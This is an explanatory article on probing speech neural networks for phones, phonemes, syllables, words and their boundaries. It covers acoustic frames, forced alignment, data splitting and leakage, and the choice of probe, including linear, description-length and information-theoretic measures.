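# Probing speech networks for phonemes, syllables, words and their boundaries

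## What is tested, and in which networks

Probing tests what information a trained neural network holds in its internal activations. A researcher runs data through the network, records the activations of one layer, and trains a small separate model, the *probe*, to predict a label from them. If the probe predicts well on data it was not trained on, the label is *decodable* from that layer. In speech research, the labels are individual speech sounds, syllables, words, and the boundaries between these units. Most of the networks were trained for other tasks, such as transcribing speech, matching spoken descriptions to photographs, or filling in hidden stretches of audio.

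### From sound to frames

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 for each second of speech. The usual first step is to slide a 25-millisecond window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds and compute one vector of numbers at each stop. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes this step in detail. The slice of audio at each stop is called a *frame*. A frame is so short that the signal within it is roughly steady, so a Fourier transform can measure how much energy it has at each frequency. A bank of filters then pools these energies along the mel scale, mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700) with f in hertz, which keeps fine detail at low frequencies and little at high ones, much like human hearing. The logarithms of the filter outputs, typically 80 or 128 per frame, form the log mel spectrum.

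*Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients*, or MFCCs, are a more compact description, computed with a further step to separate the shape of the vocal tract from the pitch of the voice. Each frame has 39 numbers: twelve coefficients and an energy value, their rates of change, and the rates of change of those. Many speech networks take MFCCs as input, and probing studies often use them as a baseline for comparison with hidden layers.

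Newer networks start from the raw waveform and learn their own frame vectors. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses seven convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. Together they produce one vector every 320 measurements, or 20 milliseconds, so a second of speech becomes about 50 vectors. Each vector covers 25 milliseconds of sound. The layers above keep this rate, so each of them also has one vector per frame, called its *hidden state*. A hidden state can include information from other frames, because recurrent layers pass information along the sequence and the attention layers of a Transformer can bring it in from anywhere in the recording.

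Frames are hard to label because no speech sound has a fixed acoustic pattern. Vowels differ mainly in their formants, the frequency bands that the vocal tract amplifies. In Jurafsky and Martin's recording of "she just had a baby", the first two formants are at 540 and 2,581 hertz in the vowel of "she" and at 930 and 1,860 hertz in the vowel of "had". But formants also vary from speaker to speaker, and the typical spectrum that Jurafsky and Martin show for "tea", which has the same vowel as "she", has its first formant at 268 hertz.

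A speech sound also varies with its neighbours, because the mouth is already moving towards the next sound while it makes the present one. *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała, 2017) recounts a 1967 experiment by Liberman and colleagues on the /d/ of /di/ and /du/. Listeners easily heard a difference between the two consonants when they were played alone, but heard the same /d/ in the whole syllables. Speech scientists call this the lack of invariance.

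### Phones, phonemes, syllables and words

A *phone* is a speech sound as a speaker pronounces it. A *phoneme* is a class of phones that function as one unit in a language for telling words apart. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the distinction with "milk" and "lean". Phoneticians call the l in "milk" dark and the l in "lean" clear, and an attentive listener can hear the difference. But no two English words differ only in which l they contain, so the two phones belong to one phoneme. By convention, phones are written in square brackets and phonemes between slashes.

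One phone can also belong to two phonemes. The p of "speak" lacks the puff of air that follows the p of "peak", and when cut out of its word it could equally be the /b/ that begins "beak". Only the context shows which phoneme it is, so a network that tracked only the local sound would get some phonemes wrong. Such cases are a minority in ordinary speech, and phone and phoneme labels mostly agree, so a probe that scores high on phoneme labels may have picked up phones rather than phonemes.

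A *syllable* is a vowel or vowel-like sound, called the nucleus, plus the consonants attached to it. Consonants before the nucleus form the onset, and those after it form the coda. "Dog" is one syllable with onset [d] and coda [g], and "catnip" is two syllables. Most of this research treats a *word* as an item in the written transcript. Syllables fit inside words in careful speech, but they often cross word boundaries in conversation. Jurafsky and Martin show a telephone speaker saying "they're kind of in between right now", where the [d] of "kind" disappears and the [v] of "of" becomes the onset of "in", so one syllable spans two words.

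Speech has no reliable equivalent of the spaces between printed words. *The Influence of Different Prosodic Cues on Word Segmentation* states that pauses are rare and irregular in continuous speech, and *Active listening* notes that silence can also fall between two syllables of the same word. A consonant like [p] or [t] can cause such a silence because the speaker briefly blocks all airflow to produce it.

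In *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe*, Bhaya-Grossman, Leonard and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell word boundaries from syllable boundaries inside words, using only 0.2 seconds of the spectrogram around each one. It reached a mean accuracy of 0.72 on English and Spanish sentences, so the sound alone holds some evidence about word boundaries. Sharp rises in loudness mark the start of many English words, but they also mark the start of many syllables. For example, the break between words is acoustically clear in "needs outfielders", but the one in "trial balloons" looks like the middle of a word. A boundary probe that scores a little above chance may have found only this acoustic evidence.

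### Three kinds of network

**Speech recognisers** turn audio into text. Older systems contained an acoustic model trained to predict phonetic units, so we would expect to find phones inside one. End-to-end recognisers map sound to letters without phonetic labels. *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Belinkov and Glass, 2017) probes DeepSpeech2, an end-to-end recogniser with two convolutional and seven recurrent layers. At each frame, it outputs a probability for each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a blank.

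Its training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), needs a transcript but no timing. A fixed rule merges repeated symbols and then deletes blanks, so "cc-aa--t" becomes "cat". The probability of a transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all frame-by-frame sequences that reduce to it, and training raises that sum. Spelling is an unreliable guide to sound. The letter c stands for [k] in "cougar" and [s] in "cell", and the network has to output the silent g in "bought".

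**Visually grounded speech models** learn from pictures paired with spoken descriptions, with no text. They are inspired by the way children hear words while looking at things. Chrupała (2021), in *Visually grounded models of spoken language*, traces the idea to Deb Roy's 1999 doctoral dissertation. Roy's system was given phoneme probabilities computed by another network, which had been trained on phonetic transcriptions, so it did not have to discover phonemes itself. The approach revived in 2015 with the Flickr Audio Captions Corpus, in which 183 speakers read out 40,000 captions for 8,000 photographs. The neural networks that followed take acoustic features as input, and whether phonemes arise in them is an open question.

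Such a network has two encoders. One turns the image into a vector, the other turns the whole utterance into a vector of the same size, and training moves matching pairs together and mismatched pairs apart. In the version that Alishahi and colleagues probed, the loss for a matching utterance u and image i is

Σ max[0, α + d(u, i) − d(u′, i)] + Σ max[0, α + d(u, i) − d(u, i′)]

where d is the cosine distance between two vectors, u′ runs over other utterances and i′ over other images. A term drops to zero once the mismatched pair is farther apart than the true pair by at least the margin α. The speech encoder is a convolutional layer and five recurrent layers over MFCCs, and a weighted average over time then produces the utterance vector. Nothing in the loss refers to any part of an utterance smaller than the whole.

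**Self-supervised speech models** learn from audio alone. They now supply the speech representations for many recognisers and spoken language models, and most of the recent probing studies examine them. The two best known, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, have nearly the same architecture (a convolutional encoder followed by a stack of Transformer layers, twelve in the smaller versions) but are trained to predict different things.

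In wav2vec 2.0 the training procedure blanks out about half of the frames before they enter the Transformer, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. That is longer than most phones, so copying from the frames on either side will rarely do. The target for each masked frame is a quantised version of the convolutional encoder's output at that point, that is, the output rounded to a combination of entries from two learned codebooks of 320 entries each. The Transformer's output cₜ for the masked frame t has to resemble the true target qₜ more than it resembles 100 distractors:

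L = −log [ exp(sim(cₜ, qₜ)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(cₜ, q)/κ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, κ is a constant, and the sum runs over the true target and the distractors. An additional loss term encourages even use of the codebook entries. The distractors come from other masked frames of the same utterance, so the speaker's identity does little to distinguish them from the target. The target describes 25 milliseconds of sound rather than a linguistic category.

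In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) replaced the contrast with a classification task. They identified three difficulties in training on speech this way: an utterance contains many sounds, there is no ready-made list of units to predict, and the units vary in length with no marked boundaries. They therefore created labels by running k-means clustering, which groups similar vectors, on the MFCCs of the training audio and giving each frame the number of its cluster, from 1 to 100. The network then learned to predict the cluster numbers of masked frames from the surrounding sound.

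After this first round, Hsu and colleagues replaced the MFCC clusters with 500 clusters of hidden states from the network's own sixth Transformer layer, and trained again on the new labels. They argue that it matters more for the labels to be consistent than correct. Because the loss counts only masked frames, the network cannot simply imitate the clustering and has to model how sounds follow one another.

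HuBERT's second training round makes probes harder to interpret, because its targets come from a network that has already learned something about speech and are further from raw acoustics than those of wav2vec 2.0. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the two HuBERT rounds as separate models, and finds that the choice of target strongly affects which layers encode which units.

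### One probe, step by step

Belinkov and Glass's study of DeepSpeech2 shows the basic procedure.

1. Freeze the network. Its weights stay fixed from here on, so the probe's training cannot add phonetic information to them.
2. Record one layer. Belinkov and Glass played the network sentences from TIMIT, a corpus of 630 American speakers with hand-corrected start and end times for every phone, and saved the hidden state of each frame. In a recurrent layer that is a vector of 1,760 numbers.
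3. Train a classifier. Each vector goes with the phone that TIMIT lists at that moment, one of 60 symbols. The probe was a small network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, which learned from 3,696 utterances. Another 400 served to choose the best version.
4. Score it on held-out speech. On 192 further utterances, the probe on the fifth recurrent layer labelled 33.67 per cent of frames correctly, against 7.25 per cent for always answering "s".

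Repeating steps 2 to 4 for every layer gives a profile of the network. A common variant averages the hidden states between the start and end of a phone and classifies the resulting vector. Alishahi et al. and Martin et al. both used this variant.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a network f that turns an input x into hidden states f_l(x) at layer l, and a probe g that maps those states to a predicted property z. The probe's score depends on the network, the probe, and the data used to train each. It measures how well g can extract z from the hidden states, but doesn't show whether f uses z.

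### Why success is not a foregone conclusion

How surprising a positive result should be depends on how the network was trained. A recogniser trained on letters is given noisy approximations of phoneme labels, and because the space is one of its output symbols, it is also given the word boundaries, though not their times. A visually grounded model is trained with one picture per utterance. Recognising the word "dog" would help it find pictures of dogs, but it could in principle recognise the word from its overall sound, without dividing it into phonemes. A self-supervised model is trained with neither transcripts nor pictures. It could conceivably meet its objective with detailed acoustic knowledge and no categories that a linguist would recognise, and de Heer Kloots and colleagues stress that such training does not obviously produce abstract structure.

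The units are already partly present in the sound. Belinkov and Glass classified phones fairly well from plain spectrograms, and Martin and colleagues decoded phoneme contrasts above chance from a HuBERT with random weights. A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds what probes achieve on the input and on the untrained network.

### Origins of the method

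Probing came to speech from research on text. Belinkov dates the first such studies to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation system in 2016, and several groups soon turned to sentence vectors. Alain and Bengio introduced the term "linear classifier probe" for image models in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema introduced the rival name "diagnostic classifier" in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), which studied how networks solve bracketed sums such as "ten minus (five plus three)". They worked out which intermediate results each of two possible strategies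 would have to keep in memory at every step, then trained classifiers to look for those results in the hidden states. The evidence favoured the strategy that keeps a running total over the one that keeps a stack of separate subtotals. In speech, Nagamine and colleagues examined in 2015 which phonetic features single units of a phoneme recogniser respond to, and the first phoneme probes of a visually grounded model and of an end-to-end recogniser both appeared in 2017. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi reviewed this early work in *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) and found that no study had reported phoneme classification from an untrained copy of the network.

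## Preparing recordings, labels and hidden states

Before training a probe, researchers have to obtain labels, match them to frames, and decide which labelled frames to train on and which to hold back. The choices made at each step can change the probe's score even though the network stays the same.

### Where the labels come from

TIMIT, which has hand-corrected phone times, is the standard corpus for phone probes. It is small, with 5.4 hours of read sentences and about 216,000 phones (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026, *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*). The Buckeye corpus has hand-corrected boundaries for English conversation. VoxAngeles has them for short recordings in 95 other languages, and Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, used it alongside TIMIT.

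Most corpora have a transcript but no timestamps, which a *forced aligner* can add automatically. The aligner looks up each word in a pronunciation dictionary to turn the transcript into a sequence of phones. This fixes the order of the phones, so the aligner mainly has to find where each one starts and ends. An acoustic model scores how well each frame fits each phone, and a search finds the division of the recording with the best total score.

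The Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA) is the most widely used aligner. In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, Pasad, Chien and colleagues used its word times for LibriSpeech, a large corpus of English audiobooks. De Heer Kloots and colleagues used WebMAUS, the web version of an aligner from Munich. Alishahi and colleagues used Gentle, which is based on the Kaldi speech recognition toolkit.

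The dictionary is a weak point. It lists a [d] at the end of "kind", so an aligner will usually label a [d] there even when the speaker dropped it. Chu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *FA-Bench* that the dictionary form differs from what the speaker said in 58.7 per cent of word tokens in Buckeye. They gave aligners the correct words for clean recordings, and between 26 and 36 per cent of the resulting phones did not match the hand transcription. Adding noise made the timing much worse but barely changed this rate for most aligners, so the mismatches came mainly from the dictionary. Some mismatches are only differences of convention, because TIMIT labels the silent closure of a [b] separately from its burst.

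Aligned labels are therefore closer to phonemes than to phones. They are suitable for studying which word forms a network distinguishes, but studying fine phonetic detail requires hand labels. MFA can choose between several pronunciations of a word, and users can add rules that generate more, such as "water" with the quick tap that Americans use for the t. When McAuliffe and colleagues trained it with such rules, its mean timing error fell from 13.8 to 12.9 milliseconds on Buckeye but rose from 11.9 to 13.1 on TIMIT.

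The table gives the errors that McAuliffe and colleagues measured for phone boundaries, with hand labels as the reference.

| Aligner and corpus | Mean error | Within 10 ms | Within 25 ms | Within 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA, TIMIT | 12.1 ms | 62% | 84% | 97% |
| MFA, Buckeye | 13.9 ms | 63% | 84% | 96% |
| MAUS, TIMIT | 11.3 ms | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| MAUS, Buckeye | 18.4 ms | 56% | 78% | 93% |

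MFA's developers ran this comparison, but Chu and colleagues obtained similar figures for MFA (11.6 milliseconds on TIMIT and 15.3 on Buckeye), and some of them work for a company with a competing aligner. Neither group tested Gentle.

Word boundaries are harder to place, and accuracy depends on the type of recording. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) reports a mean MFA error of 19.1 milliseconds on TIMIT and 36.5 on telephone conversations. A few very large errors raised the telephone mean, but 64 per cent of those boundaries were within 20 milliseconds. MFA is also less accurate on long recordings. In *FuseAlign* (2026), cutting Buckeye's interview turns into short utterances reduced its error from 42.3 to 28.8 milliseconds. Word times from a speech recogniser are a poor substitute for these alignments. In McAuliffe and colleagues' tests, WhisperX's word times were off by 110 milliseconds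 on average.

Aligners do not normally mark syllables. For Dutch, de Heer Kloots and colleagues combined the aligned phone times with syllable divisions from CELEX, a lexical database. Where no such database exists, a rule can divide the phones into syllables. The usual rule groups each vowel with as many of the preceding consonants as could begin a word. English words can start with [str] but not with [kstr], so "extra" becomes [ɛk] and [strə]. Both methods work on one word at a time, so they miss the syllables that run across word boundaries in conversation.

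### Matching times to frames

wav2vec 2.0 produces one frame every 20 milliseconds, but it returns 149 frames for three seconds of speech instead of 150, because each frame needs 25 milliseconds of sound and the last one would run past the end of the recording. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, stopped the procedure if the number of frames was not exactly as expected, since a mismatch would shift every label.

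A 65-millisecond phone covers about three 20-millisecond frames. If it lasts from 1.000 to 1.065 seconds and we number the frames from zero, frames 50, 51 and 52 lie inside it, and frame 53 contains its last 5 milliseconds and the first 15 of the next phone. One common rule gives each frame the label that fills most of it, so this phone gets three frames. Choi and colleagues instead round the start down and the end up, so the phone gets four frames, from ⌊1.000/0.020⌋ = 50 up to but not including ⌈1.065/0.020⌉ = 54.

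The choice matters more when frames are long. Rahul and colleagues studied Gemma-4-12B, a language model that takes in raw audio in 40-millisecond frames. They called a frame clean if a single phone filled at least 80 per cent of it, and 68.5 per cent of the non-silent frames qualified. On a scale from 0 to 1, their phone probe scored 0.646 on clean frames and 0.649 on all frames, so mixed frames seem to do little harm. But most of the frames in the full set were clean, and Rahul and colleagues note that a probe trained only on mixed frames would be a stronger test. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) studies an audio codec with 80-millisecond frames, where a short phone may not get a frame of its own.

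Alignment errors also make frame labels less reliable. MFA's mean error of 12 milliseconds is more than half of a 20-millisecond frame, and 38 per cent of its phone boundaries on TIMIT are off by more than 10 milliseconds. In a phone that spans three frames, the first and last labels are unreliable, while the middle one is usually right.

### Whole utterances or isolated segments

To get the hidden states of one phone or word, a researcher can run the whole utterance through the network and keep the frames between the unit's start and end. Alternatively, the researcher can cut the unit out of the recording and run only that piece. Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, call the first method *feature slicing* and the second *audio slicing*. With averaging over frames, they are

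feature slicing: r = mean( f(x)[tₛ′ : tₑ′] )

audio slicing: r = mean( f(x[tₛ : tₑ]) )

where x is the recording, f is the network up to the chosen layer, tₛ and tₑ are the start and end times, and the primes mark the corresponding frame numbers.

With feature slicing, the attention layers may have added information about the [k], the [t] and the rest of the sentence to the hidden states for the vowel of "cat" before we cut them out. A probe could then identify the vowel partly from its neighbours. Audio slicing prevents this, but a clip of 65 milliseconds is very unlike the utterances the network was trained on. A clip can even be too short for the network to process. Choi, Yeo and colleagues lengthened such clips by adding equal margins of sound on both sides. Pasad and colleagues chose feature slicing because people normally use these networks on speech in context.

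The choice between feature slicing and audio slicing can also change how a network compares with a baseline. Choi and colleagues tested whether phone vectors obey analogies such as [b] ≈ [d] − [t] + [p]. With feature slicing, 94 per cent of the analogies held in the last layer of the large HuBERT, against 19 per cent for MFCCs. Audio slicing lowered the networks' scores but raised the MFCC score to 67 per cent, probably because it normalises loudness within each phone rather than across the utterance. Much of the gap between 94 and 19 per cent may therefore be due to how the baseline was prepared.

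Feature slicing especially affects tests that compare distances between vectors directly. In the 2024 study of word pairs, it made the vectors of all words so alike that unrelated pairs were nearly as similar as two instances of the same word. Choi and colleagues suspect that context from the whole utterance had mixed into every vector. They point out that a trained probe could probably still extract the information that distinguishes the words.

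Language models that accept audio can also get context from a text prompt. Rahul and colleagues gave Gemma only the audio, because a prompt before it could have influenced the hidden states.

### One frame or an average

Most studies use mean-pooling, which averages the hidden states of a unit's frames. A 65-millisecond phone becomes the average of three or four hidden states, and a 400-millisecond word the average of about twenty. Averaging discards the order of the frames. It also relies on boundaries from the aligner, so a good score shows that the unit can be identified from the frames between two given boundaries, but not that the hidden states encode those boundaries.

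An alternative to averaging frames is to take a single frame from the middle. Comparing word pairs, Choi and colleagues found that the middle frame kept more information about the word's identity, while the average kept more similarity between synonyms. Pasad and colleagues likewise found the middle of a word most informative about its identity. Chrupała and colleagues also pooled whole utterances as a separate condition.

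Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, avoided pooling. They drew up to 15 random frames from each LibriSpeech utterance, left out silence, and labelled each frame with the phone or word spoken at that time. This produced about 230,000 examples, and repeating the main analysis with ten other random draws hardly changed the results. However, long sounds supply more frames than short ones, so a frame-level score depends more on vowels and sounds like [s] than on short sounds like [d].

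### Splitting the data

The worst way to divide the data is to assign frames to training and test sets at random. With an 80:20 split, if one frame of a three-frame phone lands in the test set, there is a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of the other two is in the training set. Neighbouring frames have similar hidden states and usually the same label, so the probe can get the test frame right by matching it to its neighbour. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well the probe would do on a new instance of the phone.

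*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) measured this kind of leakage in a probe of a text model. Its data came in pairs of near-copies with opposite labels, so leakage lowered the score. At one layer, accuracy was 0.244, well below chance, when pairs could be split between the training and test sets, and 0.56 when they stayed together. Adjacent speech frames share a label, so we expect leakage to raise the score of a speech probe.

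Splitting the data by utterance keeps all the frames of a phone in the same set. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) describes phone probes trained on a random half of each speaker's utterances and tested on the other half. The training set then contains the test voices, and it may also contain the test sentences. In TIMIT, for example, every speaker reads the same two "SA" sentences. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, left these out and used the standard division into 3,696 training and 1,344 test utterances, with different speakers in each. One recording can contain many utterances, so a split by utterance can still put parts of the same recording in both sets. *TamilEOT* (2026) reports that 511 of the 545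 recordings in a published speech corpus appeared on both sides of the split.

Having the same speakers in training and test data inflates scores more for some labels than for others. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026), systems that detect depression from speech did substantially better when the test speakers had also appeared in training. A person's diagnosis is the same in all their recordings, so a system can get it right by recognising the voice. Recognising the voice helps less with phones, because every speaker produces nearly all of them. The closest evidence is from speech recognition, where *WAXAL* (2026) reports that recognisers fine-tuned on 13 African languages kept over 94 per cent of their improvement when no test speaker had appeared in training. For phone probes, shared speakers are probably a smaller problem than shared frames, but keeping test speakers out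 of training takes little effort and rules out this source of inflation.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues instead used a single male audiobook reader. This prevents differences between voices from distorting the results, but it leaves untested whether a phone has a similar representation in different voices. One speaker may be enough for comparing layers. Choi, Pasad and colleagues repeated their word-pair analysis on five speakers separately and got nearly the same results as for the mixed group.

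Some questions require holding out whole words or syllables from training. For example, de Heer Kloots and colleagues probed for syllable types, such as consonant-vowel (CV) or consonant-vowel-consonant (CVC). If the Dutch syllable [də] were in both the training and test sets, a probe could memorise that [də] is CV. They therefore used different syllables of each type for training and testing, and did the same with words when probing for parts of speech. A probe for word identity has to learn each word from examples, so researchers can only hold out some instances of each word, preferably from utterances and speakers not used in training.

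The same dependence between frames affects error bars, because a thousand frames from one speaker are much less informative than a thousand from a hundred speakers. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) therefore computes confidence intervals by resampling whole speakers 1,000 times. Using the same split for every layer, as Rahul and colleagues did, also helps when comparing layers, because differences between them then cannot come from the data.

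### Rare labels and feature scales

Some phones are many times more frequent than others, and word frequencies vary even more, so a probe can score fairly well by favouring common labels. De Heer Kloots and colleagues took equal samples, with 50 instances of each of 37 phones and 10 of each of 250 words. This weights the labels equally but discards most of the data. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, a 2023 study covering six languages, instead drops rare labels. It excludes words with fewer than 200 samples and phonemes with fewer than 1,000, which leaves 76 words and 99 phonemes. This makes the task easier, so the scores are not comparable with those for a full vocabulary.

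Tanibata and colleagues kept all their data and gave errors on rare labels more weight in training. They also merged TIMIT's 61 labels into the conventional 39, then left out silence. Merging removes some very rare labels, but also distinctions that a study of phonetic detail might need.

The last step is usually to standardise the hidden states by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a probe with a penalty on large weights will favour dimensions with large values. The means and standard deviations should come from the training data alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a study of emotion recognition that used different speakers for training and testing. One version of the study still normalised the audio with statistics from the test speakers, which leaked information about the test set into the experiment.

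## Choosing the probe and the score

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as the layer. Each layer computes its output only from the output of the layer below, so it cannot add information about what the speaker said. It can only arrange that information so that a probe can extract it more easily. A phone probe can therefore score higher on the eighth layer of a network than on the third, even though the eighth layer contains no more information about phones.

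### Information and ease of extraction

The *entropy* H(Y) of a phone label Y is the average number of bits it takes to specify the label. For 40 equally frequent phones, that is log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. The *mutual information* between the label and the hidden states R is the number of bits saved by knowing R:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

For a recording X and successive layers R₁, R₂ and so on, the data-processing inequality guarantees that

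I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; R₁) ≥ I(Y; R₂) ≥ …

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the hidden states of the text model BERT contain exactly as much information about grammar as the input sentence does. Two different sentences practically never produce the same vectors, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from its hidden states. By this standard every layer "encodes" grammar, and so does the input. The word can distinguish one layer from another only if it means "makes easy to extract".

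The inequality applies to the hidden states of the whole recording, but a probe is usually given one frame or the average of a few. Attention can bring in evidence from neighbouring frames, so a single frame's vector can gain information about its phone from one layer to the next. When a frame-level score rises through the network, part of the rise may come from information added to the frame's vector and part from that information becoming easier to decode.

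### Simple probes or powerful ones

The usual argument for a simple probe is that later processing can also use whatever the probe can extract. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) makes this argument for networks that process graphs, and adds that a linear probe's success is easy to interpret, because it means a flat boundary separates the categories. The argument suits Transformers, because each layer begins by multiplying the hidden states by matrices, much as a linear probe does. A powerful probe may compute things that the network never did, since a probe with enough layers and training data would recognise speech from the raw waveform alone.

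Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most powerful probe available. A probe q gives each label a probability, and its average value of −log₂ q(y | r) on held-out data is its cross-entropy, H_q(Y | R). This can never be lower than the true H(Y | R), so

I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest one. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the hidden states encode the labels or the probe has learned the task. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with varying numbers of layers and kept the best.

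Their results show how far even these probes were from the ideal. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which has one fixed vector per word, on parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT's vectors identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information as fastText's. Yet the probes' estimate was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They attribute this to limited training data. They concede that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the hidden states, and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

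One solution is to make the type of probe part of the definition. If V is a family of probes, such as all linear ones, the *V-information* is

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

where each term on the right is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) notes that this never exceeds the mutual information. Unlike mutual information, V-information can rise from layer to layer even when the probe sees the whole recording. *Conditional probing* (2021) adapts it to measure the usable information that hidden states add to a baseline.

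*Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* applies these bounds to speech. It tests XLS-R, a multilingual network with 24 Transformer layers, using three probes for word identity: a linear probe, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and the remaining layers of XLS-R, fine-tuned for the task. The estimated information increased in that order. The linear probe did best in the middle of the network, but fine-tuning recovered more word information from the later layers, which evidently hold it in a less accessible form. The linear probe's peak flattened without the rarer words, and linear probes for phonemes had no such peak. So the best layer for words can depend on the probe and the word list.

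The study attributes the linear probe's peak to a trade-off between falling information and rising accessibility. This may not be the whole explanation, because the linear probe received the average of a word's frames, and that average can gain information from one layer to the next. The fine-tuned probe has fewer layers left to work with at higher layers of the network, so part of its decline near the top reflects a weaker probe.

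The same study proposes a definition of ease. If a linear boundary separates two equally frequent categories with margin d, a linear probe can estimate the mutual information to within e^(−d). But multiplying the probe's weights by a constant multiplies d by the same constant, so the margin is useful for comparing layers only if the size of the weights is limited.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to extract labels from hidden states as well as how well a probe predicts them. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states x₁ to xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁ to yₙ. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because labels it considers likely get short codes, but Alice has to send the probe too, and a complicated probe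 takes many bits.

The *online code* avoids sending the probe's weights. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with no probe, at log₂ K bits each for K categories. Both then train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(next block of labels | its hidden states)

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. A layer from which the probe learns quickly gives a short code. Voita and Titov placed the block ends at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 per cent of the data and so on, roughly doubling up to 100. This requires ten probes, but their training sets together are only about as large as the full dataset. With speech, each block should consist of whole utterances, just as training and test sets should.

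The *variational code* counts the cost of the probe directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_θ∼β [Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits for the probe, and the second is the number for the labels. For either code, dividing n log₂ K by L gives a *compression* score, which can be compared across datasets of different sizes. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to compare phonological features across languages, though in networks trained on text.

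Voita and Titov tested description length on the text model ELMo, using real part-of-speech tags and tags assigned to words at random. On the lowest layer, probes predicted the random tags with 96.3 per cent accuracy and the real ones with 93.7 per cent. But the variational code for the random tags was much longer, at 267 kilobits against 163, because the probe had to memorise them. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy ranked the two sets of tags wrongly eight times, while description length always ranked them correctly. Changing the random seed could also reverse the accuracy ranking of the upper two layers, but their code lengths stayed well apart. Description length still depends on the family of probes, but in these tests it was much less sensitive than accuracy to the details of probe design.

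### Trained classifiers

*Logistic regression* is the standard linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the hidden state h for each category k and turns the sums into probabilities:

p(k | h) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σⱼ exp(w_j · h + b_j)

A linear support vector machine also draws flat boundaries but places them to maximise the margin. Both miss information that lies only in combinations of dimensions. Suppose one category has the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two numbers have the same sign in one category and opposite signs in the other, but no straight line separates the categories.

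A *one-hidden-layer network* can solve this problem:

p(· | h) = softmax(W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

where σ is a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The extra power brings many more parameters. For hidden states of 768 numbers and 38 phonemes, logistic regression has about 29,000 parameters, while a network with 256 hidden units has about 207,000.

Tanibata and colleagues trained a linear probe and a neural network probe on phonemes in HuBERT. At the end of training, the average score over the top three layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72 for the linear probe and 0.74 for the network probe. At an earlier checkpoint, the scores were 0.56 and 0.61. The linear probe thus recovered most of the phoneme information that the larger probe found. The best layer was also the same for both probes at all three checkpoints compared.

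A *nearest-neighbour* classifier gives each test vector the most common label among the k closest training vectors. Khorrami and Räsänen (2021), in *Can phones, syllables, and words emerge as side-products of cross-situational audiovisual learning?*, used one to test for non-linear separation of phones, syllables and words in visually grounded models. This classifier can follow class boundaries of any shape, but it cannot learn to ignore irrelevant dimensions. If the largest differences between vectors come from the speaker's voice, the closest vectors may be from the same speaker rather than the same phone.

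### Comparing distances

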